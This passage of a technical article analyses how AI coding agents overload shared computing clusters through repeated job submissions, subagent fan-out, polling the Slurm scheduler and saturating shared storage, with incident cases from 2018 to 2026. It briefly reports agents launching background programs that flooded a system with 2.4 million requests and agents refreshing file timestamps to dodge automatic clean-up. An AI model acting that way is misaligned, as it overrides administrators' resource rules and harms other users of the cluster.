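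Agents resubmitted about 1.9 times as fast as people, a much smaller difference than the twentyfold gap in command rate. The difference is probably smaller because both have to wait for the job to start and produce something. At the median pace, the ten rounds in the earlier example would take an agent 2.7 hours and a person five hours. If the flood began at midnight, either could reach the tenth round before anyone arrived at work, but a person would have to stay awake to keep resubmitting.

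The cancellations are harder to interpret. Agents often cancelled a job soon after inspecting its output, and most cancellations were followed by a new submission. Cancelling and resubmitting creates extra work for the scheduler, as does checking on each job more often than people do. But the cancellations also mean that agents were stopping jobs that had gone wrong, which saves GPU time that a runaway job would waste.

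The memory figures are the strongest evidence that agents don't blindly repeat themselves. A job that has run out of memory will usually do so again unless something changes, so p is close to 1. Agents almost always changed the memory request, while people left it alone 40% of the time. Some of those people may have fixed the program instead, for example by loading less data at once. Memory failures are also labelled unusually clearly, and agents might do worse with an error that doesn't indicate its cause. Even so, a single agent that can still see its last failure looks less likely than a person to repeat it.

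The pace of resubmission also depends on how people set up the agent. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent designed and trained neural networks on another shared Slurm cluster. It ended its turn after every submission, so it used no tokens while the job waited or ran. The wait in the queue was often the longest part of the cycle. An agent that isn't running can't submit a second copy of a job during that wait, but when it resumes it needs a reliable record of what it has already submitted.

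### When a new session has lost the record

Most of what an agent knows about its jobs is in the text of its current session. If the session ends, the next one has to work out what happened from the files on disk. Suppose an agent submits 200 jobs at six in the evening and the login node restarts at nine. A new session finds the results folder empty because the jobs are still waiting, concludes that they were never submitted, and submits them again. Slurm treats these as 200 new jobs, since there can be good reasons to run the same script twice.

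If jobs wait 24 hours and a new session starts every six hours, the agent submits four copies of the sweep, or 800 jobs, before the first result appears. The job count grows linearly, so more slowly than in the r = 2 case, but the duplicates may also lengthen the queue and delay the results that would have revealed the agent's mistake.

Zheng and colleagues warn that an agent recovering from an interruption may repeat job submissions in this way. The risk is realistic on a cluster where the median agent process was 7.5 days old, long enough for maintenance or a crash to interrupt many of them. They didn't count duplicate submissions, but they found that 57% of agent users who had any failures had the same one on at least two separate occasions, a median of 9.1 hours apart. They attribute this to knowledge from one session not carrying over to the next. That explanation fits well with the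 3% figure, which concerns what agents do while they can still see the failure. The study gives no equivalent figure for people, who also forget.

The standard protection is to make submission idempotent, so that submitting a job twice has the same effect as submitting it once. Amazon's cloud lets customers attach a token to a request for a new machine, so that repeating the request doesn't start a second one. A harness could do something similar on Slurm by building each job's name from its settings and searching the queue and the accounting records for that name before submitting. This adds one query per sweep and would prevent all 600 duplicates in the example.

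### Agents that start agents

Many harnesses let an agent delegate parts of its task to subagents, which are agents with their own instructions and working text. Delegation is useful when a task divides into independent parts. But if subagents can also delegate, their number grows like the number of jobs in the r = 2 flood.

OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, limits each agent to five active subagents by default to prevent what its documentation calls runaway fan-out. Because the limit applies to each agent separately, three levels of delegation could produce 5 subagents on the first level, 25 on the second and 125 on the third without any agent exceeding it. If each of the 125 then submits a sweep of 20 jobs, one user request produces 2,500 jobs.

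The defaults for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are stricter. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that Codex starts subagents only when the user asks, keeps at most six agent threads open at once, and doesn't let subagents start their own. It advises users to keep this last default, because deeper delegation can turn a broad instruction into repeated fan-out. The limit of six doesn't restrict how many subagents can run one after another. An experimental Codex tool reads a table and starts one subagent for each row, so a file with a thousand rows could start a thousand subagents.

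That tool could also cause duplicate jobs on a busy cluster. By default, each subagent has 30 minutes to finish, and its row shows an error if it exits without reporting a result. A subagent that submits a training job and waits for it could easily run out of time while the job is still in the queue. If the main agent then reruns every row with an error, it submits those jobs again.

In Claude Code, the model itself can decide to delegate a task, which it does when the task matches a subagent's written description, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The number of agents then depends partly on how much effort the model thinks the task deserves, and models have not always judged this well. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that early versions of its web-research system started 50 subagents for simple questions. Vague instructions also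 led several subagents to do the same searches. Adding explicit rules to the prompt helped, such as using one agent for a simple fact and two to four for a comparison. Those models are well over a year old and current ones probably judge better, but a duplicate training run wastes far more compute than a duplicate web search.

### Many copies, one choice

A flood can occur even if no single agent submits too many jobs. If 100 agents face the same problem and each responds with ten extra jobs, the scheduler receives 1,000 extra jobs. Copies of one model often respond to a problem at similar times and in similar ways, without the variation that people tend to show.

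Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents making the same choices. When 30 agents began building a game together, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to make something impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that could compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

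*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a test in which 16 agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each had one job to complete. They could send it to a server that handled six jobs per round or to one that handled two, and after each round they saw how many requests each server had received. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose the larger server. The ten it couldn't serve then all moved to the smaller server, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to the larger one. Two jobs were left after three rounds, although using both servers fully would have finished all 16 in two. The jobs finished sooner when the researchers hid the request counts.

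This happened even when the agents couldn't copy one another. In a later test, nine agents received identical information and chose a server at the same moment, without seeing each other's choices. The two servers had room for eight jobs in total. Four of the five models sent all or nearly all their requests to the larger server, so only about six jobs finished. Every copy of Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose the larger server even when told that nine agents were competing.

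Giving each agent a different random number, with no instruction to use it, helped some models. Groups running GPT-6.1 Sol completed an average of 7.25 jobs when their numbers differed, compared with 5.12 when all nine agents had the same number. Sol chose the larger server about equally often in both conditions, so the improvement came from agents in the same group choosing differently. Jitter spreads out retries in a similar way. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also improved, but Haiku and Luna hardly changed. When six jobs were waiting instead of nine, sending them all to one server lost nothing because there was enough room.

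Using a mixture of models may not prevent overload. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that mixing models increased overload when the shared resource was scarce. This is limited evidence against mixing models, because the experiment used seven agents built on six very small models, with at most 410 million parameters each, and the identical agents that did best were a mathematical baseline. Each baseline agent chose independently at random, using a probability the researcher had already set to suit the available capacity. Identical agents that adjusted to experience did worst. Independent randomness seems to help, but a mixture of models doesn't guarantee it. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) suggests that different personalities don't guarantee it either, because agents that have them can still fall back on the same rules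 of thumb, such as assuming that a recent trend will continue.

The most extreme flood comes from another experiment in the August post, in which Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs in. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 of them, about one in 20,000. At 30 requests a second, a single program would need 22 hours to send that many. The post doesn't give the number of agents or how many jobs the system could have accepted, so we can't tell from the 117 accepted jobs how much useful work the flood displaced.

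An experiment like this can show that capable models, given an ordinary goal and no malicious instruction, will produce a flood under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions occur. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models, though it still expects them to behave more alike than people would. The Harvard data may hint at this similarity. Agents sent 1.07% of their jobs to the cluster's test partition, a group of nodes for short trials, compared with 0.29% for people. Agents across several products may have converged on the fastest queue, but agents also run more short trials than people do.

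Whether constant polling helps also depends on the rules of the real queue. Slurm normally keeps a waiting job in the queue until it can run, so resubmitting it 30 times a second brings no advantage. But if a site rejects submissions above a per-user limit, an agent with more jobs to submit has to try again later, and the agent that tries most often gets the next free place.

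## How the scheduler is overloaded

Job submissions, status queries, job starts and job ends all compete for the time of Slurm's controller, and a busy agent can cause many of each.

### What the controller does for each job

When a submission arrives, the controller checks who sent it and whether that account may run the job. It then adds the job to its list and saves a record to disk so that a restart doesn't lose the queue. In *High Throughput Computing*, a set of SchedMD slides, Gardner (2019) counts at least one new directory and two new files per job and lists this disk's speed among the main limits on throughput. By default, the controller also tries to place each new job immediately. A job array saves some of this work because 10,000 tasks arrive as one request, whereas a shell loop sends 10,000 requests.

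A status query takes less work. squeue requests the records of waiting and running jobs from the controller, which copies them into a reply. sacct, which also covers past jobs, normally queries the accounting database instead.

To start a job, the controller chooses nodes, marks them as taken and sends them the job. When the job ends, the nodes report back and run any clean-up scripts. The controller frees the nodes and sends a usage record to the accounting database. Freeing the nodes can trigger another pass through the queue.

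All this work uses the same records of jobs and nodes. If two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) changed the records at once, the controller could give one GPU to two jobs. Slurm prevents this with locks. Threads that only read the records can share a lock, but a thread that changes them must hold it alone while the others wait. Gardner calls the controller "highly threaded but not highly concurrent", meaning it can have hundreds of requests open but make progress on only a few. Extra processor cores therefore help less than a higher clock speed. Extra threads can make things worse because they compete with the scheduling threads for the locks. SchedMD's *High Throughput Computing Administration Guide* advises most sites to consider reducing the number of threads.

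Sites can add to the problem by running a small script on every submission, for example to check the user's account or choose a partition. SchedMD advises busy sites not to write this script in Lua, a common choice, because the controller holds internal locks while the script runs and can run only one copy at a time. If the script takes 20 milliseconds, the cluster can accept at most 50 submissions a second.

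According to SchedMD, Slurm can sustain 500 simple batch jobs a second. Harvard's cluster averaged about three, but the difference isn't a reliable measure of its spare capacity, because the higher figure depends on simple jobs and suitable settings. Some of the settings SchedMD suggests for speed, such as running jobs in order of arrival, would disable the fair-share rules that a shared cluster needs.

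### The Kubernetes API server and its store

A Kubernetes site can run several copies of the API server, so it doesn't depend on one process to answer requests. But the copies normally keep their records in one shared database, called etcd. Etcd usually runs on three or five machines, one of which acts as leader, and a write takes effect only after a majority of them have saved it to disk. Adding machines makes the records safer but doesn't increase the number of writes etcd can handle.

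Kubernetes makes about five writes for even a short-lived pod: when it creates the pod, assigns it to a node, records its start, records its end and deletes it. An agent that launches 2,000 one-minute experiments therefore causes about 10,000 writes, and Kubernetes logs further events for each pod. A sweep that crashes within seconds causes at least as many writes as one that runs all day.

Queries can also overload the API server. Well-designed programs open a "watch", a lasting connection through which the server sends them each change. An agent that repeatedly runs the ordinary listing command instead gets the whole list every time. With 10,000 pods and 10 kilobytes per record, each list is 100 megabytes, and a few dozen such requests at once could exhaust the server's memory.

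The database can also fill up. At its default limit of 2 gigabytes, it rejects new writes until an administrator frees space. Kubernetes keeps the records of finished jobs until somebody deletes them, unless the job has an expiry time. About 200,000 leftover records of 10 kilobytes each would reach the limit. Running pods usually continue, but Kubernetes can't place new ones or replace those on a failed node.

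### Two thousand jobs, polled every five seconds

Suppose an agent has 2,000 jobs in a Slurm queue and checks each one every five seconds. The controller then receives 400 requests a second. If it can answer 500 a second, the simplest queueing formula gives the mean response time:

R = 1/(C − L)

Here C is the capacity and L the load, both in requests per second. At a load of 400, the mean response takes 10 milliseconds, which nobody would notice. Another 450 jobs raise the load by 22%, to 490, and the mean response time tenfold, to 100 milliseconds.

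With 3,000 jobs, the load is 600 requests a second and the formula no longer applies. The backlog grows by 100 requests a second. After 50 seconds, a new request has 5,000 others ahead of it and must wait ten seconds. By default, Slurm waits only that long for a reply, so from then on commands time out for everyone.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at random, that the time to answer each one follows an exponential distribution with a fixed average, and that a single server takes them in order. It also assumes that the queue has no size limit and that no request is abandoned. In a real controller, several threads can read the records at once, which shortens waits, but loops that an agent started together may send their queries at the same time, which lengthens them. The capacity of 500 is also only an example, since SchedMD's figure of 500 counts jobs run rather than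 queries answered.

For agents, the most doubtful assumption is that the load stays the same when responses slow down. Many polling loops send a query, wait for the answer and then pause. If 3,000 loops each pause for five seconds, the response time settles at about one second, because each loop then sends one query every six seconds, for a total of 500 a second.

A loop with no pause doesn't ease off in this way. Zheng and colleagues found that agents often poll in tight loops, and in their example the shell runs squeue again as soon as the previous call returns. If we ignore the time each command takes to start, 2,000 such loops would keep the controller constantly busy and make everyone's commands wait about four seconds. Five thousand would increase the wait to the ten-second limit.

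On Harvard's cluster, agents made 3.18 scheduler queries per submitted job, compared with 1.87 for people. Among heavy users, agents made up to 14 times as many queries per job as people did. Agent users also submitted about five times as many jobs each, so they probably each sent around nine times as many queries.

These averages are still far too low for most jobs to have been polled every five seconds, because each job would then receive three queries in its first 15 seconds. If the averages held for all 7.1 million jobs, the whole cluster received about eight queries a second on average. The monitor missed some short commands, but the true average was probably still well below the 400 queries a second in the example. Polling is therefore more likely to overload the scheduler through a burst of queries or a few heavy users than through typical use.

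Other software also polls the scheduler. In the forum thread *Frequency of SLURM calls from OOD*, an administrator reports that a web portal for clusters seemed to run squeue every five to ten seconds for each logged-in user, and that some of the calls timed out. At that rate, 200 logged-in users would generate 20 to 40 queries a second, in addition to any from agents.

### Why polling grows faster than the number of jobs

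An agent that polls every unfinished job sends more queries per job as the queue grows, because each job waits longer. Suppose the cluster completes 500 of the agent's jobs an hour, and the agent checks each unfinished job every five seconds, or 720 times an hour. A burst of 1,000 jobs takes two hours to clear. The average job is unfinished for one hour, so the agent sends 720,000 queries. A burst of 2,000 jobs takes four hours to clear and the average job is unfinished for two, so the agent sends 2.88 million queries, four times as many for twice the jobs.

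The replies can grow as well. In a Slurm support ticket, *Handle squeue filtering for --nodelist within the slurmctld to minimize data transfers* (2018), an administrator with thousands of jobs queued measured over 2 megabytes of traffic for a single call. The call asked for one user's jobs on one node, but the controller sent data about all the running jobs. A network link of 1 gigabit per second can carry only about 60 replies of that size each second. If replies grow in proportion to the queue, doubling the burst produces eight times as much data in total. Slurm may filter these replies better today, but a request for the full list still produces a larger reply when the list is longer.

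Zheng and colleagues also argue that agents poll each job more often as they submit more of them. The ratio of up to 14 among heavy users fits this, but it comes from comparing different users over less than a month. Following the same agents as their queues grew would be a better test.

Most of these queries are unnecessary, because one query can cover all of a user's jobs. An agent that checks all 2,000 jobs with one query a minute replaces the 24,000 queries a minute that 2,000 separate five-second loops would send. In *Some examples of stupid things to do on LUMI*, the operators of LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, recommend polling no more than once a minute and warn against using a standard command that refreshes the list of one's own jobs every two seconds. The squeue manual page, quoted in the forum question *why are repetitive calls to squeue in slurm frown upon*, advises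 against running squeue from loops at all, because enough calls can amount to a denial of service.

### Jobs that end too soon

The controller does roughly the same work to start and finish a job whether the job runs for ten seconds or two days. If a cluster has 1,000 GPUs, all running one-GPU jobs, the controller starts and finishes one job about every 29 seconds when jobs last eight hours, and about 33 jobs every second when they last 30 seconds.

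Finished jobs also count toward Slurm's limit on job records. By default, the controller holds at most 10,000 records and keeps each one for five minutes after the job ends. At about 33 jobs a second, finished jobs alone would reach the limit, and the controller would reject new submissions from everyone. Sites can raise the limit or delete old records sooner.

Short jobs matter because each one takes the scheduler as much work as a long one. At Harvard, 32.7% of agents' jobs ended within a minute, against 9.3% of people's. By five minutes the shares were nearly equal, at 55.9% and 53.9%. Zheng and colleagues report that the cluster's administrators had already noticed frequent rises in load from repeated short trials. Such trials are often still a good use of GPUs, since they can catch a mistake before a long run.

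Giving short jobs priority could make this worse. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an agent might then split a long run into five-minute pieces, with a checkpoint after each. A 48-hour run would become 576 jobs.

Slurm can reduce the work caused by a burst by responding to many events with one scheduling pass. In SchedMD's example, a site sets a minimum of two seconds between passes, so that 100 submissions within two seconds trigger one pass instead of 100. Some jobs start slightly later as a result.

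Jobs that crash as soon as they start are especially hard on the controller. Each crash frees a node, the scheduler puts another faulty job on it, and that job crashes too. This cycle nearly halted Harvard's scheduler on 1 May 2020, according to *Scheduler Drowning in RPC Storm* (Edmon, 2020), a support ticket from one of the cluster's administrators. Edmon found at least four users whose jobs were ending almost immediately, some because they had failed or run out of memory and others because they had finished. A status report from that evening shows 41,684 waiting jobs and an average response time of 49 seconds for job submissions.

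The same report shows that the controller was handling only about 19 requests a second, far below the 500 assumed above. Nearly 90% of the requests came from the system account that Slurm's own programs use on the nodes, so restricting users' queries would have done little to reduce the load. When Edmon cancelled the faulty jobs in bulk, the cancellations caused another wave of completions, and the scheduler stalled again. The ticket was closed as fixed in a later release of Slurm, so a software fault may have contributed. The jobs predate today's coding agents and almost certainly came from people and their scripts.

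*Two Users Cancelling Thousands of Jobs* (Edmon, 2019) reports an earlier case at Harvard, on 6 November 2019, when two people locked up the controller by cancelling thousands of jobs. A SchedMD engineer replied that cancelling waiting jobs should be easy, but that stopping running ones can be very slow because the controller has to wait for their nodes to respond. An agent that cancels a large sweep after realising it is wrong is acting sensibly, but it could cause the same problem.

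### A full queue beside idle GPUs

Users usually notice an overload when their commands hang or time out. GPUs may also sit idle while thousands of jobs wait, because the scheduler can't reuse a node until it has processed the end of the previous job. In the May 2020 incident, Slurm's log shows that this step took 1,268 seconds (about 21 minutes) for one job. On a node with eight GPUs, that delay would waste almost three GPU-hours after a job that may have run for only a few seconds.

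Jobs that are already running usually continue. During a slowdown in June 2023, FAS Research Computing told Harvard's users in *Slurm scheduler slowness/delays* that jobs should run as expected once launched, although the scheduler might not respond to commands. But a long training run that submits its own successor may fail to do so, and a job with several steps may be unable to start the next one.

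An overloaded scheduler can also keep placing jobs while leaving users' requests unanswered, as happened at Harvard in early 2025, according to FAS Research Computing's *Slurm performance issues*. The same account describes a separate stall when many array jobs ended together and a new Slurm feature increased the load from each. It calls this problem "High Agent Load", where "agent" means the part of Slurm that sends messages to nodes, not an AI agent.

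Too many waiting jobs can also overload the scheduler. On 25 November 2019, nearly 50,000 waiting jobs made status commands time out at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). *Slurm Slow to Respond on Taki* (Prouty, 2019) reports that running jobs seemed unaffected. Prouty had to lengthen the time-out to get any information, then cancelled a few tens of thousands of jobs. On the first weekend of August 2026, over 9,000 concurrent submissions overwhelmed the scheduler on another UMBC cluster and left jobs waiting indefinitely, though no jobs were lost, according to *chip SLURM Job Queueing Issue* (Ballantine, 2026). Neither notice identifies who or what submitted the jobs. An agent is a realistic possibility in the 2026 case, but a person could also produce 9,000 submissions with one short loop.

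### One query and a crashed scheduler

Administrators report that polling often overloads the scheduler. DTU Physics' *Slurm operations*, a guide from the Technical University of Denmark, describes it as common for users to bombard the controller with many requests a second. In the February 2023 mailing-list thread *speed / efficiency of sacct vs. scontrol*, Laehnemann (2023) asked which command a workflow program should use to check its jobs. Chris Samuel, who helped run a large cluster, replied that repeated queries to the controller can badly damage scheduling because they take read locks. Samuel's team had many times tracked down users doing this and redirected them to sacct, which queries the accounting database instead of the controller.

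But the accounting database can also be overloaded. On Friday 29 May 2026, one user's large sacct query made the database machine at Harvard run out of memory and crashed the scheduler, according to FAS Research Computing's *Cannon cluster down*. Scheduling normally continues when the accounting database is lost, so this was an unusually severe result for one command. The incident is listed as a major outage of 66 hours, but the times in IsDown's *Cannon cluster down* (2026) show that the cluster was accepting jobs again within an hour of the first notice. Administrators limited queries to one day of records over the weekend and later raised the limit to seven days.

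FAS Research Computing attributed the query to "a user" and asked everyone to make sure their AI agents limit their queries. The request suggests the administrators were worried about agents, but it doesn't establish that an agent ran this query, which a person could easily have typed.

LUMI's *AI agent guide* also lists runaway loops and aggressive Slurm queries among the ways an agent can disrupt the machine. A draft of the guide says that polling has made Slurm unresponsive in the past, and that some users lost access until they could prove they had fixed their tools. The draft doesn't date these incidents or attribute them to agents.

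None of the dated incidents described so far is confirmed to have been caused by an agent. People caused the Harvard overloads of 2019 and, almost certainly, 2020, and the source of the 2026 cases is unknown. Agents may have caused some of the 2026 cases undetected, because they use their owners' accounts. The process records that Zheng and colleagues used at Harvard begin more than five weeks after the May crash, so they do not cover it.

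## How shared network storage is saturated

An agent can slow a cluster without submitting a job, because all login and compute nodes share the same storage. That storage can run short of four resources, and adding more of one rarely relieves a shortage of another.

| What runs out | Ordinary agent action that uses it up | What other users notice |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata operations per second | Searching a large folder and everything under it | Listing or opening files takes seconds or minutes |
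| Bandwidth (bytes per second) | Loading data or saving checkpoints in many trials at once | Training and large copies slow down |
| Capacity (total bytes) | Keeping every checkpoint and log from a sweep | New files fail with a "no space" error |
| Number of files | Installing a new software environment for each trial | The same error, although the disks have free space |

### One search, request by request

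Suppose an agent looks for where a project sets its learning rate by running a recursive text search from the top of the lab's shared folder. The search program first sends a READDIR request, which returns the names in that folder. For each name, it then typically sends a LOOKUP request, which finds the record behind the name, and a GETATTR request, which returns the type, size and permissions. The program opens, reads and closes each file, and repeats the whole process inside each subfolder.

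A folder of 100 files therefore needs about 201 requests before the program reads any text, and opening and closing the files can add 200 more. Zheng and colleagues point out that on a protocol such as NFS, which many sites use to share files, each request is a separate trip across the network. The real number can be lower because some systems return names and attributes together and each node keeps recent answers in memory.

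*Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, a guide from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), warns that agents often search the file tree to orient themselves, and that searching from a high-level folder slows the file system for everyone. The same search on a laptop uses a local disk and affects nobody else.

Searching took about 43% of agents' turns in the benchmark traces that *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) analyses. Agents needed 3 to 6 search turns per run when the files had descriptive names and were all in one folder, and 7 to 16 when the files had random names and were spread through a deep directory tree. Agents also kept no memory of the layout between sessions, so 42% of directory listings repeated one that another session of the same model and harness had already made.

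### Fifty agents and a million files

Suppose 50 agents each walk a tree of one million files, at two requests per file, and the metadata server can handle 100,000 requests a second:

50 × 1,000,000 × 2 = 100,000,000 requests

100,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

The agents' requests take 17 minutes to process at the server's full capacity, or 33 minutes if other users already need half of it.

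The effect on other users depends on how many requests the agents have waiting at once. If a request normally takes half a millisecond, a search program that waits for each answer before sending the next request sends 2,000 a second, and fifty such programs reach the server's limit of 100,000 a second. But some search tools, such as ripgrep, work in parallel. If each of the 50 agents uses 16 threads, 800 requests are waiting at any moment, and each takes 800 ÷ 100,000 seconds, or 8 milliseconds. A colleague who lists a folder of 1,000 files, at two requests per file, then waits 16 seconds instead of one.

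That assumes the server takes requests in the order they arrive. *Sandia Labs Lustre Filesystem Customer IO DOS Mitigation* (Aguilar and Peters, 2025) reports that Lustre, a parallel file system that many supercomputers use, works this way, and that this makes it easier for a single user to bog down a server.

The example is close to a worst case in how little it benefits from caching. If all 50 agents run on one login node, that node may serve many of the later requests from its own memory. Caching helps much less when the agents run on 50 different nodes.

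The assumed server speed is reasonable for a mid-sized system. *PADLL* (Macedo, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) reports that a Lustre file system at ABCI, a Japanese supercomputer used mostly for AI, averaged 200,000 metadata operations a second over 30 days, with peaks of a million. At that peak rate, the agents' requests would take only 100 seconds, but a system that large also has more users competing for it.

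A bandwidth chart may not show a heavy metadata load. For about a week, the ABCI system received more than 120,000 metadata operations for every gibibyte of data it read or wrote.

### The commands that agents ran at Harvard

Zheng and colleagues found that agents on Harvard's cluster performed about 7.9 times as many tree walks per user as people did, and 6.7 times as many recursive searches. Agents also made 433 calls to tools that read or edit files per 100 jobs submitted, 28 times the rate for people, who made 15. The gap per user is probably larger, because agent users also submitted more jobs each.

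Much of the 28-fold difference comes from how agents read files. A person opens a file once in an editor and scrolls through it, but an agent can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so it often reads a long file in slices, running a new command for each.

These figures count commands that the monitor saw on login nodes, which can differ greatly from load on the storage servers. Printing the first 50 lines of a file generates a handful of requests and one tree walk can generate millions, yet each counts as one command, as does a person's hour in an editor. The figures also leave out whatever the jobs do on compute nodes, and a monitor of separate commands would miss the file reads that some harnesses do inside their own program. The tree-walk and search ratios are therefore better evidence of metadata load than the 28-fold figure, though neither ratio shows how many files each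 command touched.

### Bandwidth, and why small trials can be heavy

*PRISM* (Kumar, Prativadi and colleagues, 2026) describes storage on three research clusters at Meta, each with more than 8,000 GPUs. One storage server had a peak bandwidth of about 150 gigabytes a second. An agent that started 250 trials, each reading images at 600 megabytes a second, would use all of it.

Small models can put more load on storage than large ones. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre supported the training of Apertus, an open language model released in September 2025. The 8-billion-parameter version produced a higher sustained read load than the 70-billion-parameter one, even on fewer nodes, because a small model processes its data faster. Read problems that the team thought it had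 solved came back. Agents tend to run their trials on small models because these use less GPU time, but a sweep of them may put a heavy load on shared storage.

Before training its models, the Apertus project converted the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model reads. With the best settings, this took only about 60 node-hours, compared with over 6 million GPU-hours to train the largest model. But the final run and the tuning before it put so much load on the shared storage that the file system was temporarily less available to other users. The tuning involved trying different file sizes, file counts and numbers of workers, the kind of sweep a researcher might now give to an agent.

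Checkpoints cause shorter bursts. If 20 jobs each save a 100-gigabyte checkpoint at once, storage that can write 100 gigabytes a second needs at least 20 seconds, and may need much longer in practice. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that checkpoint saves on a 504-GPU cluster averaged 16% of the storage's maximum write bandwidth while requests queued up. At that rate, the 20 checkpoints would take about two minutes.

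Saving can also use up metadata operations, because many training programs write a separate file for each process. The Texas Advanced Computing Center, or TACC (unrelated to the Hong Kong cluster in the paper of that name), advises users to avoid writing one file per process because it quickly overwhelms the metadata server.

### Disks that fill up

Saved outputs multiply in the same way as jobs. If a sweep has 120 runs, and each run trains a billion-parameter model and keeps ten checkpoints of 14 gigabytes, the sweep leaves 16.8 terabytes on disk. A sweep of 1,440 runs leaves about 200 terabytes. BriCS's *Storage spaces*, the storage guide for the British supercomputer Isambard-AI, lists a limit of 5 tebibytes (5.5 terabytes) for each user's temporary scratch space and 200 tebibytes (220 terabytes) for a project. The smaller sweep would need about three times a user's scratch limit, and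 the larger one would nearly fill the project's storage.

When an agent fills a storage quota, it first affects its own jobs and perhaps its colleagues on the project, but without a quota every user of the cluster is at risk. TACC sets no quotas on its scratch file systems and instead deletes older files when total usage gets too high, so one user's forgotten checkpoints could cause someone else's data to be deleted sooner.

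On Harvard's cluster, Zheng and colleagues saw agents update the timestamps on large numbers of files so that automatic clean-up would not remove them. This keeps the disks full and requires at least one metadata operation per file.

Demand for storage can rise faster than administrators can plan for. On one of Meta's clusters, the Lustre file system's capacity grew by over 125% in 90 days in late 2025, and the largest increase came within about two weeks. Kumar and colleagues do not say how much of this growth came from agents.

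Agents also save records of their work, such as conversations and copies of the files they have read. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) compares eight agent frameworks and finds that these records took up as much as 24,033 times the space of the agent's useful output. At that ratio, a 10-kilobyte report would come with about 240 megabytes of records. That is small compared with one model checkpoint, so the records probably matter only when thousands of sessions accumulate.

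### A billion small files

A file system can also run out of inodes while it still has plenty of free space. Each file or folder needs an inode, a record that holds its metadata. *Agentic Ops* (Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of inodes in Lustre is fixed when administrators create the file system.

Software environments use inodes quickly. A Python environment with the usual machine-learning libraries can easily contain 50,000 files. An agent that builds a new environment for each of 200 trials, to keep the trials isolated, would create 10 million files. On Isambard-AI, where each user may have a million files on scratch, it would reach the limit at the 20th trial.

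Isambard-AI ran out of inodes before those limits were in force. Gilham and colleagues, who help run the machine, reported in July 2026 that one user had accumulated about a billion files and several other projects had over 100 million each. The billion files took up only about 47 terabytes (roughly 0.2% of the machine's main file storage), so a limit on bytes would not have stopped the user, who was scaling up a simulation and didn't know that the number of files mattered. The team doesn't attribute the files to an agent.

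A Japanese supercomputer, TSUBAME4, came close to the same failure. On 9 July 2026 the Center for Information Infrastructure (2026), which runs it, warned that the number of files on its fast storage had far exceeded projections. If the count reached the limit, users would be unable to create new files there and might be unable to log in. The centre was considering cutting each home directory's limit from 2 million files to 200,000. It named Python packages and virtual environments as one source of large numbers of files, but did not mention agents.

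### How this reaches a training run on other GPUs

The 64-GPU training job from the earlier example shares no GPUs with the agents, but it loads its data from the same storage and saves its checkpoints there.

Most training programs load data ahead of time, which hides short delays. If each step takes half a second and the program keeps eight steps' worth of data ready, it can absorb a four-second stall. After that, the affected worker has nothing to compute and holds up all the others. If each of n workers has a probability q of stalling on a given step, the probability that the whole job stalls is

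P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 64 workers has a 0.1% chance of stalling on a given step, about 6% of steps stall. If overload raises that chance to 1%, 47% of steps do. With 4,096 workers, the largest scale the Apertus team used, even a 0.1% chance stalls 98% of steps. These figures assume that workers stall independently. When one overloaded server delays many workers on the same step, fewer steps stall in total.

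*Sharing a Fabric with Collective Communication* (2026) measures such stalls over 5,120 training steps. With data on Lustre, 28% of steps took over a second and the worst took 54.9 seconds. When software fetched each piece of data from Lustre once and kept it closer to the GPUs, 4.7% of steps took over a second and the worst took 10.3 seconds. Most of the delay came from waiting for data, but storage traffic also slowed some steps by crossing the network the GPUs used to combine their results. The experiment compares ways of storing the data, so it doesn't measure how much delay another user's agents would add.

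A metadata overload slows some training runs much more than others. The Apertus data filled 63 terabytes but only about 2,800 files, so once a job has opened them, an overload barely affects its reading. A model that trains on millions of separate images has to contact the metadata server constantly. *FalconFS* (2025) describes a simulated test on 10 million small files. In it, Lustre could keep only 32 GPUs at least 90% busy, while a rival system built for small files could keep 80 that busy. That system's developers ran the test, but it suggests that such a job can have little spare metadata capacity even before an agent starts searching.

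Checkpoints are vulnerable in both cases because saving one usually creates new files. In a simple set-up, all the GPUs stop until the save is complete. At Meta, a fault in one vendor's storage software made opening a file take about five seconds when many processes tried at once, and loading a checkpoint took up to eight times as long. A saturated metadata server delays the same requests, although other users' load didn't cause the slowdown at Meta.

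If the 17-minute overload completely freezes our 64-GPU training job, it wastes about 18 GPU-hours. The same freeze would waste over 1,100 GPU-hours on a 4,096-GPU job. A missed checkpoint can waste more than the freeze. If one of the 64-GPU job's hourly saves fails and the job crashes during the next hour, it loses an average of 96 GPU-hours of work instead of 32.

### Cases from 2018 to 2026

Single users were overloading shared file systems well before coding agents existed. *An Innovative Tool for IO Workload Management on Supercomputers* (Huang and Liu, 2018) includes part of the access log for Stampede2, a supercomputer at the Texas centre. On 8 January 2018, administrators blocked a user for excessive metadata activity from jobs with more than 48 tasks per node. On 15 February they blocked another, whose storage benchmark runs were affecting everyone on the scratch file system. They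 imposed two more blocks on 13 March and 10 April, the second for excessive metadata activity on the file systems that hold users' home and work folders.

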